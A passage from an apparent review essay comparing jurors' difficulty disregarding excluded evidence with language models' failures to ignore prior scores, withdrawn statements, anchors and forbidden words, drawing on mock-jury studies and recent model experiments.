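The paper reports an h of 0.003 for the models and cites values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people. The excluded wiretap that raised convictions from 56% to 82% has an h of about 0.57, so the human range is plausible for an ambiguous trial. But that range comes from mock trials and other experiments with quite different tasks, and the researchers did not give the nine cases to people. The hundredfold difference between models and people could mostly be due to how clear the rules were.

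Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared a model with judges more directly by giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. However, students in the same experiment responded much as GPT-4o did, so indifference to sympathy is not unique to models.

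### Earlier scores shown to a grader

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. If a text fails and is revised and graded again, the prompt may still contain the earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether that score affects the new one.

Eight models graded 20 fixed texts, including summaries, stories and answers to factual questions, on a scale from 0 to 5. A text needed a 4 to be accepted. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In others, the researchers also described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score. They presented this score as genuine but chose it at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality.

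The experiment produced 185,271 valid gradings. For seven of the eight models, the added details lowered the average grade by more than chance would explain. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.01 for the exception, Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's acceptance rate also fell by 22 percentage points.

Every earlier score was a failing one, so these drops are movements towards it. But the other details also suggested that the text had already failed, so the experiment cannot fully separate their influence from that of the number. Most of these prompts did not tell the models to ignore the earlier score, and a model that treated it as another grader's honest opinion had some reason to use it.

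In a test on a single summary, the researchers warned GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier score and other revision details. They also asked the model to analyse each grading criterion separately before giving a score.

| Prompt | Grade with no earlier score | Grade with an earlier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Warning to disregard | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |
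| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |

The warning left the drop about the same size, and step-by-step analysis increased it. But the warning also raised the grade when there was no earlier score to disregard, perhaps because it told the model to grade solely by the criteria. In the usual comparison of three groups, which uses the standard grade of 4.245 as the baseline, the warning closed 53% of the gap. But when the baseline was 4.500, the grade given with the warning and no earlier score, the gap was slightly wider than without the warning. The second comparison is fairer because both prompts contain the warning. Experiments on jurors cannot easily make this comparison, since a judge would have no reason to tell jurors to disregard something they never heard.

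The warning did change how GPT-4.1 used the earlier score. With the standard prompt, each additional point in the earlier score raised the new grade by 0.27 points. With the warning, the value of the earlier score made almost no difference. Assuming a linear relationship, an earlier score of 1.0 lowered the grade by about 0.8 points without the warning, and a score of 3.9 lowered it by about 0.05. With the warning, either score lowered it by about 0.46, so GPT-4.1 still graded the summary more harshly when the prompt showed that an earlier attempt had failed.

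The same warning seemed to work better when GPT-4.1 classified marketing messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly and showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label as if it were the earlier decision. Without the warning, the wrong label reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label, with a margin of error of about five points.

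That average does not show that some individual decisions changed. GPT-4.1 labelled 163 messages correctly when it had the warning but no earlier label, and it got seven of those wrong when the prompt included the earlier label. Since overall accuracy stayed the same, it must have switched from wrong to right on at least seven other messages.

Both results make sense if the warning stops GPT-4.1 from copying an earlier decision but not from reacting to its presence. The model can react by grading more strictly, which lowers the score. It has no obvious way to be stricter when choosing among three categories, so the earlier decision has little influence once the model stops copying the label. This is only a guess, since the researchers tested the warning on one summary and one company's messages.

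The warning was also less effective on another 222 messages, which the older classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 did much worse on these. Under the standard prompt, it corrected 21.6% of the errors when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. With the warning, it corrected 29.7% and 22.5%. The warning therefore reduced the loss from seeing the old label from about 10 points to 7.

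### Models as mock jurors

Several researchers have used models as mock jurors, but they were studying other influences on verdicts. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Jurors* (2025) used three models to repeat a human experiment on sexual assault cases, varying the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay in reporting. On average, the models put the probability of guilt slightly higher than people did (64% against 59%), but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people.

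Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models act as jurors with different political views in 500 invented criminal cases. In some versions, the defendant made an emotional statement. The cases were controversial by design, yet adding the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged between 68% and 86% of the time, depending on the model. With the statement, 15 of the 20 models became slightly harsher on average. The models were free to use the statement, so the experiment does not test whether they could have ignored it.

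Using models to predict how jurors respond to excluded evidence would also be risky. Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked models and hundreds of people to rate from 0 to 10 how incriminating various confessions were. On average, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 2.3 points lower than people's, and Gemini 2.5's were 0.8 points higher.

No published experiment appears to have tested models with the full three-group design, including a judge's order to disregard an item of evidence. The closest equivalent, *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), had models speak as characters in a game. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion then asks the character, who speaks no Spanish, what the mechanics said. The model can read the Spanish but has to answer as if it couldn't.

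Each scene has a second version with a different hidden fact, to measure how often a model would name the right fact by guessing. In other versions, the character understands the speech and may repeat it. Together, these versions roughly correspond to the three groups of jurors.

Zhang tested 11 open-weight models. Their characters revealed the content of speech that they could not have understood or heard. This happened 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain when the speech was in a language the character did not know, and 72 points more often when the character could not hear it. When asked separately, most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

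Five of the six proprietary models rarely revealed such speech. GPT-6 Sol did so at most 1 percentage point more often than guessing would explain. When the character could understand the speech, GPT-6 Sol used the same kind of information in about 99% of replies. Together, these results give a closure of about 99%. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, revealed speech in a language the character didn't know 26 points more often than guessing would explain.

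Compliance could also depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. Gemma 4 31B never revealed unheard speech in one version of the test, but changing only the layout of the scene data raised its rate of doing so to 62 points.

These scenes differ from a trial because a character who missed a remark can say so, while a juror has to reach a verdict and a grader has to give a score. Most of the prompts also described what the character could perceive, without directly ordering the model to ignore anything.

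### Irrelevant and informative items

The hardship stories and the earlier scores suggest the hypothesis that models can ignore information that has no bearing on the answer, but not information that seems to indicate the answer. Several other results fit this hypothesis. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested models that judge whether requests and responses are safe, and found that completely irrelevant text did not affect most of them.

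Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save from death. Adding short cues, such as a survey result or the user's preference, shifted the choices by 15 percentage points on average. Repeating the prompts without a cue changed the choices by only 1.1 points. The cues' effect remained in a comparison with irrelevant sentences of similar grammar.

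Past decisions can also be hard to ignore, even when a model is given written rules to apply. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of earlier cases made four of seven models more likely to reach the same decision. The effect was 39 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and an instruction reduced but did not remove it. The largest Claude and GPT models showed no such effect. But when the prompt omitted the outcomes, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer applications after reading past cases that merited approval than after reading cases that merited refusal, perhaps because the new applicant looked weaker by comparison.

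Irrelevant information can also influence a model. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a shoplifting case. The prompt first mentioned the total from a roll of two dice, and changing that total changed the sentence implied by the model's answers. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that an unrelated sentence about computers could weaken a model's support for "Berlin" as the answer to a question about Germany.

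A statement can also keep some influence after the prompt corrects it. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026), a prompt says that a meeting is on Thursday and then corrects the day to Monday. Compared with a prompt in which Thursday was the day of a dinner instead, the withdrawn statement raised the odds of the model continuing with "Thursday" rather than "Monday" by a factor of roughly 2 to 10 in eight of nine models. A model can still answer "Monday" if it was confident enough to begin with. When the researchers blocked the model from directly accessing the withdrawn statement when answering, the influence persisted in six models, because their representations of later words, including the correction, already contained it.

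A model's ability to ignore an excluded item seems to depend at least as much on whether the permitted information settles the answer as on whether the item is informative. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B for anchoring, in which estimates move toward a number shown beforehand. Its index is 0 if this number, the anchor, has no effect and 1 if estimates move all the way to it. For general-knowledge questions the median was 0, because the model gave the answer it had already learned. For invented quantities, which it could not have learned, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if wrong, and followed them when they were unsure.

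This would explain why the hardship stories did not influence a decision that depended on a credit score of 680, while an earlier score influenced the grade of a summary, which has no single correct value. It also fits the dice result, since many sentences for shoplifting are defensible. The proprietary models in Zhang's experiment succeeded with highly informative facts, but they could always give a suitable answer, that the character had not understood.

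Jurors show a similar pattern. In the 1973 experiment by Sue, Smith and Caldwell, an excluded recording affected verdicts only when the other evidence was weak, and the wiretap experiment used a deliberately ambiguous case. People also respond to plainly irrelevant numbers when the evidence leaves a wide range of answers open. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* cites an experiment in which legal professionals threw two dice before choosing a sentence, and the total influenced their choice.

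But informativeness does not fully explain what people find hard to ignore. In a study by Wistrich and colleagues, most judges acquitted a defendant whose excluded confession was strong evidence of guilt. In the experiments by Pickel and colleagues, mock jurors ignored neutral testimony but not unusual testimony, although both helped the prosecution. People with some relevant knowledge also tend to rely partly on an anchor, whereas gpt-oss-120B either ignored it or followed it almost completely.

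A reason to distrust information may help both jurors and models disregard it. In *Bruton*, Justice White argued that jurors can disregard an accusation if they can see why its source is unreliable. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Given only the documents, GPT-5.5 caught 23 of 24 such errors. When the prompt also included a record that wrongly listed the old standards as still in force, it caught only 9.

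A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but also brought back false alarms. It helped Gemma 4 26B much less. This warning may have worked better than the one Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 because it included a specific reason to doubt the record, while theirs gave no reason to think the earlier score was wrong. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks.

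## Whether excluded information is used from inability or unwillingness

A juror who votes guilty partly because of a confession that the judge struck may have tried to ignore it and failed, or may have decided that it matters too much to ignore. The verdict is the same either way, but an unwilling juror might comply after hearing a good reason for the rule, while a juror who is already trying needs some other kind of help.

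To test whether people are unable or unwilling to ignore excluded evidence, such as a confession, psychologists keep the evidence the same and vary the judge's reason for excluding it. The reason should make no difference if people are unable to ignore the evidence, but if they are unwilling, they should comply more often when the reason convinces them. Wistrich and colleagues distinguish intrinsic rules, which exclude evidence to make verdicts more accurate, from extrinsic rules, which serve other purposes. A juror who cares only about reaching the right verdict has a motive to obey intrinsic rules but not extrinsic ones.

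### Changing the judge's reason

In 1997, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers tested this with mock jurors in the case of a man accused of killing his ex-wife and a male neighbour. The evidence was weak except for an intercepted phone call in which he confessed. The judge told some jurors to ignore the call because the recording was unreliable, and others because nobody had obtained a warrant. As Dietvorst and Simonsohn recount in *Intentionally Biased* (2019), many jurors voted not guilty when the recording was unreliable, but guilty votes were much more common when the only problem was the missing warrant.

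This is hard to reconcile with the view that people cannot ignore what they have heard, since both groups had learned of the same confession. But it does not fully show that jurors can ignore a confession they believe. Jurors who cannot make out the words on a recording have little to ignore. A juror who disregarded the judge's orders and gave all evidence the weight it seemed to deserve would also be less likely to convict when the recording was unreliable. Justice White drew a similar distinction in *Bruton* between an accusation that jurors distrust and a confession that may well be true.

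### People who use the information on purpose

Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue that people can generally ignore information but often don't want to. They began with classic experiments in which researchers had assumed participants would agree that they should ignore certain information. One was a version of Fischhoff's work on hindsight, in which people who learn the correct answer to a question about the war between the British and the Gurkas tend to overestimate how many others would get it right.

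Dietvorst and Simonsohn asked people whether knowing the answer would make such predictions more accurate. Chicago Booth Review's *You Can’t Ignore What You Already Know* (2019) reports that 73% thought it would. Most people responded similarly in a second study, which asked about predicting what less informed people would expect a company to earn. These participants may have been right, because knowing the correct answer to a history question helps to predict people's choices if they choose that answer more often than any other.

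The third study is the most direct test of willingness. Participants first said whether they would use the correct answer, if they knew it, to predict another person's response. The researchers then chose at random who would learn the answer. Learning it raised predictions only among participants who had said they would use it.

That is good evidence that some people can ignore an answer if they want to. It is weaker evidence that willingness makes the difference, because the researchers did not assign willingness at random. People who planned to use the answer may also have found it harder to imagine not knowing it. A quiz answer is also probably easier to ignore when making a prediction than a confession is when deciding a murder case.

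Their fourth study, with 571 participants, used the murder trial again and reproduced the difference between the unreliable recording and the recording made without a warrant. Jurors' desire to use the recording statistically accounted for the difference. That analysis is less convincing than the randomized comparison, because jurors who had decided to convict may have said they wanted to use the recording to justify their verdict. In another version, the judge explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants, and guilty votes fell. The explanation did not make the recording less believable, so this result avoids the problem with the 1997 comparison. It suggests that at least some jurors had been choosing to use the recording.

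### Jurors and judges who seem to be trying

The wiretap experiment by Engel and colleagues fits this account less well. Giving the legal reason did not work better than the plain admonition, although they had expected it to. The judge named the constitutional right the police had violated but did not describe what would follow if courts tolerated such violations. That may explain the difference, since Chicago Booth Review reports that jurors in Dietvorst and Simonsohn's study complied more often when the explanation was more detailed. The groups were also small enough for a modest benefit to go unnoticed.

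The bonus for matching the verdicts of unexposed jurors did not eliminate the wiretap's influence either. Jurors seem to have been unable to set the confession aside, since the money gave them a reason to do so. But a guilty verdict also earned the bonus, so the experiment would have been a better test if most of the unexposed jurors had acquitted.

The political scientist Jonathan Casper studied how jurors decide whether to award damages to people who sue the police over illegal searches. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reports that jurors awarded punitive damages 52% of the time when they knew the search had turned up wrongdoing, and more than 65% when it had not or they did not know the result. A judge's order to ignore the result did not solve the problem. The newspaper described these jurors as unable to disregard the result "even if they try", but they may have been unwilling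 to because they disliked the idea of giving money to a criminal.

Judges are a better test, because they know the reasons for the rules and have sworn to apply them. In the study by Wistrich and colleagues, the consultant's taped talk with his lawyer influenced even judges who had ruled it privileged. Most of them probably were not knowingly defying their own ruling. Yet most judges acquitted a defendant whose confession they had excluded, so judges can sometimes disregard strong evidence. Both inability and unwillingness probably play a role, depending on the person and the evidence.

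### One story of the case

The main theoretical argument for inability comes from the story model of jury decisions, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and early 1990s. As Sklansky describes it, jurors build a story from the evidence, their knowledge of the world and their general expectations about why people act as they do, rather than assigning a probability to each piece of evidence and combining the results. They compare possible stories by how coherent each one is and how much of the evidence it accounts for. After the judge explains the law, they choose the verdict that best fits their story.

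The legal scholar Dan Simon adds that the influence runs in both directions. The evidence shapes the story, and the story then changes how jurors interpret the evidence. Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, describes a consequence that researchers call coherence shifts: even when both sides have a compelling case, people tend to end up highly confident in one of them. (Engel and colleagues adapted their theft trial from a case that Simon had designed.)

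A confession can therefore keep its influence after a juror sincerely stops relying on it. Suppose a juror starts with even odds of guilt and hears twelve other pieces of evidence that balance out. If the confession makes each of them seem 10% more incriminating, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1¹², or about 3. The juror now puts the chance of guilt at 76%, without giving any weight to the confession itself. Pennington and Hastie would not expect jurors to multiply odds like this, but the example shows how small changes in interpretation can combine to have a large effect.

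To undo this, a juror would have to work out what every other item would have meant without the confession. Wistrich and colleagues call such lasting influence mental contamination, and connect it to the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and need a further step to reject it. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right, a juror has already begun to use a confession by the time the judge excludes it.

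The story model predicts that excluded evidence will change how jurors rate the admissible evidence, but the results are mixed. The students in Fischhoff's hindsight experiments reinterpreted other facts, but the jurors in the liquor store trial did not. Sklansky accepts that jurors interpret evidence as a whole, but thinks scholars are wrong to conclude from this that instructions must fail. A juror who cannot completely disregard a confession may still be able to give it much less weight, as the experiments on willingness also suggest.

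### How a withdrawn statement stays in use

Models also build an interpretation from everything in their context, and researchers can trace how. At every layer, a transformer's attention operation stores two vectors for each token: a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. The model computes a third vector, called a query, from the position it is currently processing and compares it with all the earlier keys. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of its value that the model adds to the current position. In the standard design, these shares sum to 1 and none is exactly zero, so even a poor match contributes a little.

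The vectors for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In the example where the meeting's day is corrected from Thursday to Monday, the model has already computed its vectors for "Thursday" when it reaches the correction, and it does not revise them. The correction can change only what the model computes afterwards.

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Xiang Ding measured how much a withdrawn statement still matters, using 200 short texts about things like meeting days, start times and where people live. After the correction, each text continued with words such as "To confirm, the meeting is on". Ding compared the model's probabilities for the withdrawn and corrected answers as the next word:

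M = ln P(Thursday) − ln P(Monday)

The pull of the withdrawn statement is M in this text minus M in a control text, where Thursday is instead the day of a dinner. The control accounts for the fact that merely mentioning a word can make a model more likely to repeat it. The pull is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A pull of x nats multiplies the odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by eˣ.

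The pull in eight of the nine models was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, which corresponds to the factor of roughly 2 to 10 given earlier. Suppose a model's odds of "Monday" over "Thursday" would be 99 to 1 without the pull. A pull of 0.6 nats raises the chance of "Thursday" from 1% to 1.8%, and a pull of 2.3 nats to about 9%.

In six models, the old value influenced the answer through later parts of the text, including the sentence that replaced Thursday with Monday. This resembles the story model of juror reasoning, in which a confession affects how jurors interpret the testimony that follows. In the other three, the withdrawn statement influenced the answer more directly.

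These results are limited evidence about chatbots, because a correction is not an order to ignore something and seven of the nine models were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Of the two models with that training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a pull of 1.8 nats towards the old value, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved 2.2 nats away from it, which looks like overcorrection. Qwen's base version had a pull of 1.35 nats towards the old value. Attention makes it easy for withdrawn information to persist, but further training can apparently change what the model does with it.

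Ding's main experiment used sentences that readers tend to misread at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The reader takes the deer to be what the man hunted, then has to abandon that reading at "ran". In a 2006 study that Ding describes, people who had just read such a sentence continued "While the nurse washed" with something for her to wash 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma that prevented the misreading. Readers have no motive to hold on to a misreading, so this seems to be a small but fairly pure case of inability.

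The models showed a similar effect. On average across 22 models, the abandoned reading influenced later sentences about three-quarters as much as a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer.

### Anchors in the early layers

Another way to look for inability in a model is to test it for numerical anchoring. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The anchor clearly influenced the answers to 22% to 61% of the questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates.

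The researchers then traced the effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They disrupted the model's processing of the text and restored its original internal values a piece at a time, to see which pieces brought back the original answer. The words related to the anchor mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. The anchor therefore seems to affect how the model represents the question well before the final layers produce an answer.

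*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* found that the anchor's influence starts in an early layer. This is consistent with inability, but the paper traced only ten questions in one small model, and later layers could in principle counteract the influence. Asking the same model to think carefully did not reduce the share of anchored questions, which went from 35% to 37%. Lack of effort is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the prompt did not tell the model to ignore the anchor. The paper also cites evidence that anchoring depends on the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, so the effect isn't a fixed result of the transformer design.

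### What unwillingness could mean for a model

We can call a model unwilling if it can give the answer the instruction requires, but its training has made another answer more likely. Defined this way, the distinction between inability and unwillingness is useful even if the model doesn't want anything.

A model might use excluded information even when it is able to ignore it, because training rewards correct answers. Suppose a model has learned that an event happened, and a forecaster without that knowledge would have given it a 30% chance. If the model follows an instruction to ignore the outcome and forecasts 30%, its Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it forecasts 95%, its score is 0.0025, which is much better because lower scores are more accurate. Training that scored forecasts only by accuracy would therefore discourage compliance whenever the excluded knowledge was useful. Training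 that rewards following instructions would encourage compliance, but only if the developer could tell whether the model had complied.

Li and colleagues suspect that such a conflict explains why reasoning models had larger gaps in their forecasting test, though that evidence is weak. Zhang's role-playing experiment is better evidence that some failures are not due to inability. Most models could correctly state what a character had heard, but still had the character reveal things it had not heard. GPT-6 Sol almost never made this mistake, so at least one language model can do the task.

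Researchers could test a model as Kassin and Sommers tested jurors, by giving it the same excluded confession with different reasons for ignoring it. They could also train the model on examples of compliance, which is impossible with jurors. If the model complied after a few examples, it probably had the ability already, but extensive training might create the ability. Training determines both what a model can do and what it tends to do, so the line between inability and unwillingness is less clear for models than for people.

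### The argument from jurors to models

The similarities suggest an argument by analogy:

1. Jurors' verdicts often still reflect evidence that a judge has told them to disregard.
2. This happens partly because the evidence changes how they interpret the rest of the case, and partly because they think that using it will make the verdict more accurate.
3. Models have counterparts to both causes. Attention carries an excluded item into the model's representation of later text, and training rewards correct answers.
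4. Decision makers that fail for similar reasons tend to fail in similar conditions.
5. So models will often fail to ignore an excluded item, especially if it is informative and the permitted evidence does not settle the question.

Experiments on models already directly support the conclusion, so the argument is mainly useful for predicting untested cases. Its third and fourth premises are its weakest. Similar behaviour can have different causes, and the counterparts in the third premise are similar only in broad outline. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that anchors changed models' answers and also a measure of how much the anchor contributed to those answers, but the two changes were not always in the same direction. The paper warns against concluding that models reproduce the mental processes behind human anchoring.

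One objection is that a model has no personal stake in the verdict. A juror may fear freeing a murderer or resent being told how to think, which psychologists call reactance. If jurors' unwillingness comes mostly from such feelings, a judge's explanation may work by changing how they feel about the rule, and there is little reason to expect the same effect on a model. This objection does not affect the argument from inability, because people can misread a sentence without having any stake in it. It also does not rule out a conflict between a model's training for accuracy and its training for obedience.

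If a hardship story has influenced a model's loan decision, the lender can give the same application without the story to a fresh copy of the model, which will have no memory of it. A court would have to hold a new trial with a new jury. Using a fresh copy removes only information that was in the context. If a model learned an election result in training, every copy has that result in its weights.

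Finally, researchers can change a model's internal states directly, which no judge can do to a juror. In the sentence about the deer, Ding replaced the model's representation of "the deer" with one from a version that prevented the misreading. This removed almost all of the lingering effect in the two largest models.

Editing the model was less successful with corrected statements. Ding replaced the model's representation of the withdrawn statement with one computed as if the word "Mistake" had come before it. In the eight models that the withdrawn statement had influenced, between 72% and 108% of that influence remained. Ding had expected the replacement to work better, so researchers who can edit a model may still not know what to edit.

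## When the instruction to ignore makes matters worse

In a mock trial from the 1950s, part of the University of Chicago's research on juries, jurors had to set damages after a car accident. Some learned that the defendant had insurance, and the judge told some of those jurors to disregard it. Wilson, Spellman and York (2014) recount in *Beyond Instructions to Disregard* that the jurors who received this instruction awarded more than those who heard about the insurance without an instruction and those who thought the defendant had none.

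Discussions of such backfires often lump together four effects with different causes:

- Rebound means that trying to suppress a thought makes it come to mind more easily. The jurors try not to think about the insurance and end up thinking about it more.
- Reactance is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom to decide. The jurors resent the order and use the insurance because the judge forbade it.
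- Signalling means that the objection or instruction marks the item as important. The jurors reason that the insurance must matter if a lawyer wants to hide it.
- Overcorrection means adjusting too far. The jurors award less than they would have if they had never heard about the insurance.

Overcorrection moves the verdict away from the excluded item, so it is not a backfire, but the verdict still differs from what it would have been without the item. Any of the other three could have raised the damages, so the insurance experiment cannot show which one did.

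### How often instructions backfire

Instructions backfire much less often than they fail or only partly work. Of the 33 studies of mock jurors that Sklansky lists, five report a backfire. About a dozen report that the instruction failed without making matters worse, and the other sixteen that it worked at least partly or in some conditions. (The count is rough, because several results are hard to classify.)

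Even five may overstate how often the instruction backfired. Most of these experiments were small, and if the instruction had no effect, instructed jurors would still convict more often than uninstructed ones in about half of them by chance. Journals may also be more likely to publish a backfire than a finding of no effect, because a backfire is more surprising.

The meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues can't show how often instructions to ignore evidence backfire. It found that the evidence still had some influence after an instruction, but that doesn't mean the instruction increased its influence. A few instructions could also have backfired without the average showing it.

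Chance differences between groups can look like a backfire. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) gave 624 people a written case about a fatal shooting in a bar fight. The conviction rate was highest among those who learned of the defendant's old conviction and read an instruction to disregard it, higher even than among those who learned of it without any objection. But the differences between the groups were well within chance, and the old conviction had no detectable effect of its own that an instruction could have magnified.

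Courts sometimes act on the belief that instructions to disregard evidence backfire. Sandberg and colleagues describe the case of John Antonio Poole, whom a Michigan court sentenced to life in prison without parole. His uncle had implicated him while negotiating a plea bargain, and Poole's lawyer did not object when the jury heard this hearsay. Poole argued on appeal that his lawyer had served him badly. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the remark would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the usual presumption that jurors follow instructions, which can defeat a defendant's appeal when the lawyer did object and the judge gave the instruction.

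### White bears and mental control

The psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues published the best-known experiment on rebound in 1987. They asked students to say whatever came to mind for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Some students first had to try not to think of one, and kept failing. When then asked to think of a white bear, these students did so more often than students who had been free to think of it from the start.

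Judge Jerome Frank had used the same idea decades earlier, when he compared instructions to disregard evidence to telling a boy to stand in a corner and not think of a white elephant. He credited the story to Mark Twain. Sklansky could find no such story by Twain, and suspects Frank mixed up a Twain title with Tolstoy's memory of a childhood game about a white bear.

Wegner's explanation, ironic process theory, is that suppressing a thought takes two mental processes. One is a deliberate search for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which requires staying sensitive to that thought. Checking takes little effort, so it continues when the person is too tired or busy to keep up the search. The unwanted thought then comes to mind more easily than if the person had not tried to suppress it.

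Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under a heavier mental load responded more to inadmissible evidence in a Stroop task, which tests how much a word's meaning interferes with naming the colour of its print. Jurors seem likely to have the same problem, because they have to follow testimony and remember long instructions at the same time.

But a juror who thinks about a confession more often does not necessarily give it more weight. The juror might remember each time that it does not count, which is all that judges ask. There is good evidence that rebound affects people's thoughts, but little evidence that it changes verdicts.

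### Forbidden words in language models

Telling a model not to mention sheep means using the word "sheep", and naming a word tends to make a model more likely to produce it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested whether this causes something like rebound. Their dataset, ReboundBench, has 5,000 prompts built from a template. One prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids any mention of sheep, and continues with filler text about cows and pigs.

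The filler was up to 1,024 tokens long. It was either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of the surrounding text without the forbidden word. The researchers then measured how likely the model was to produce the forbidden word next, and compared this with its likelihood after the longest fillers:

Δ = log₂ p(word after this filler) − average log₂ p(word after the longest fillers)

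Δ is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the probability. If the probability of "sheep" is 0.1% after the longest fillers and 0.8% just after the instruction, Δ is 3 bits. Mann and colleagues count any positive value as rebound.

They found rebound in most of the nine open models they tested. It was generally strongest with related filler and weakest with repetition. They take this to mean that repetition helps suppression. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rebound peaked at about 13 bits with related filler and 6 bits with repetition. In Bloom-560M and Qwen3-14B, however, repetition produced about as much total rebound as related filler.

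The paper also concludes that rebound grows stronger with longer filler, but its detailed results mostly show the opposite. Wherever rebound occurred, it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the filler texts. This looks more like the effect of recently naming a word, which fades as other text follows.

The effect is hard to attribute to the instruction because both sides of the comparison contain the same order not to mention the word and differ only in the filler. To show a backfire, the researchers would need to compare the order with a prompt that names the word without forbidding it. At the peak of 13 bits, the word was about 9,000 times more likely than after the longest fillers, but the order might still have made it less likely than it would be after a plain mention.

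The results are also weak evidence about current chatbots. Several of the models, including GPT-2, had no training in following instructions, and the researchers measured probabilities without checking whether the models wrote the forbidden words. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, showed little or no rebound. It is probably one of the better guides to newer systems, though Mann and colleagues treat it as an outlier.

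Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, came closer to the comparison needed to show a backfire. They gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", covering 17 concepts. Some prompts also asked the model to include a white bear, some told it not to mention one, and some did neither.

The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal vectors whether a concept is present. A score near 1 means that the probe can easily recover the concept. These are the average scores at the words associated with each concept:

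| Layer | Concept not mentioned | Concept forbidden | Concept requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

When a prompt forbade a concept, the concept was far easier to recover than when the prompt never mentioned it, but usually a little harder to recover than when the prompt requested it. The same order appeared in Llama, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it, for example as a large white Arctic mammal. Forbidding a concept did not generally make it more active than mentioning it, which would be the strong form of rebound.

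There were exceptions in the early layers. At the last token in layer 3, forbidden concepts scored 0.67 and requested ones 0.37. This difference may only reflect where the concept's name appeared, because the sample prohibition ends with "white bear" and the sample request ends with "in the description".

The order evidently changed the model's text far more than its internal trace. Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how close each text was in meaning to the concept, and found averages of 0.275 with no mention, 0.284 when it was forbidden and 0.395 when it was requested. The order therefore closed about 93% of the gap between the requested and no-mention averages, compared with about 10% for the probe scores in layer 12. The two scales are not strictly comparable. Both percentages probably overstate the order's effect, because a request to include something should have more influence than a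 mere mention.

The researchers interpret the small rise from 0.275 to 0.284 as leakage of the forbidden concept, but this is doubtful because telling the model not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers, produced a higher score, 0.299. They also report that the model never named a forbidden concept, but they removed texts that did so before analysing the results. The forbidden group has 375 texts, while the group whose prompts never mentioned the concept has 408. If the missing 33 texts all named the concept, the true rate was about 8%, not much lower than the 10% in the group with no mention.

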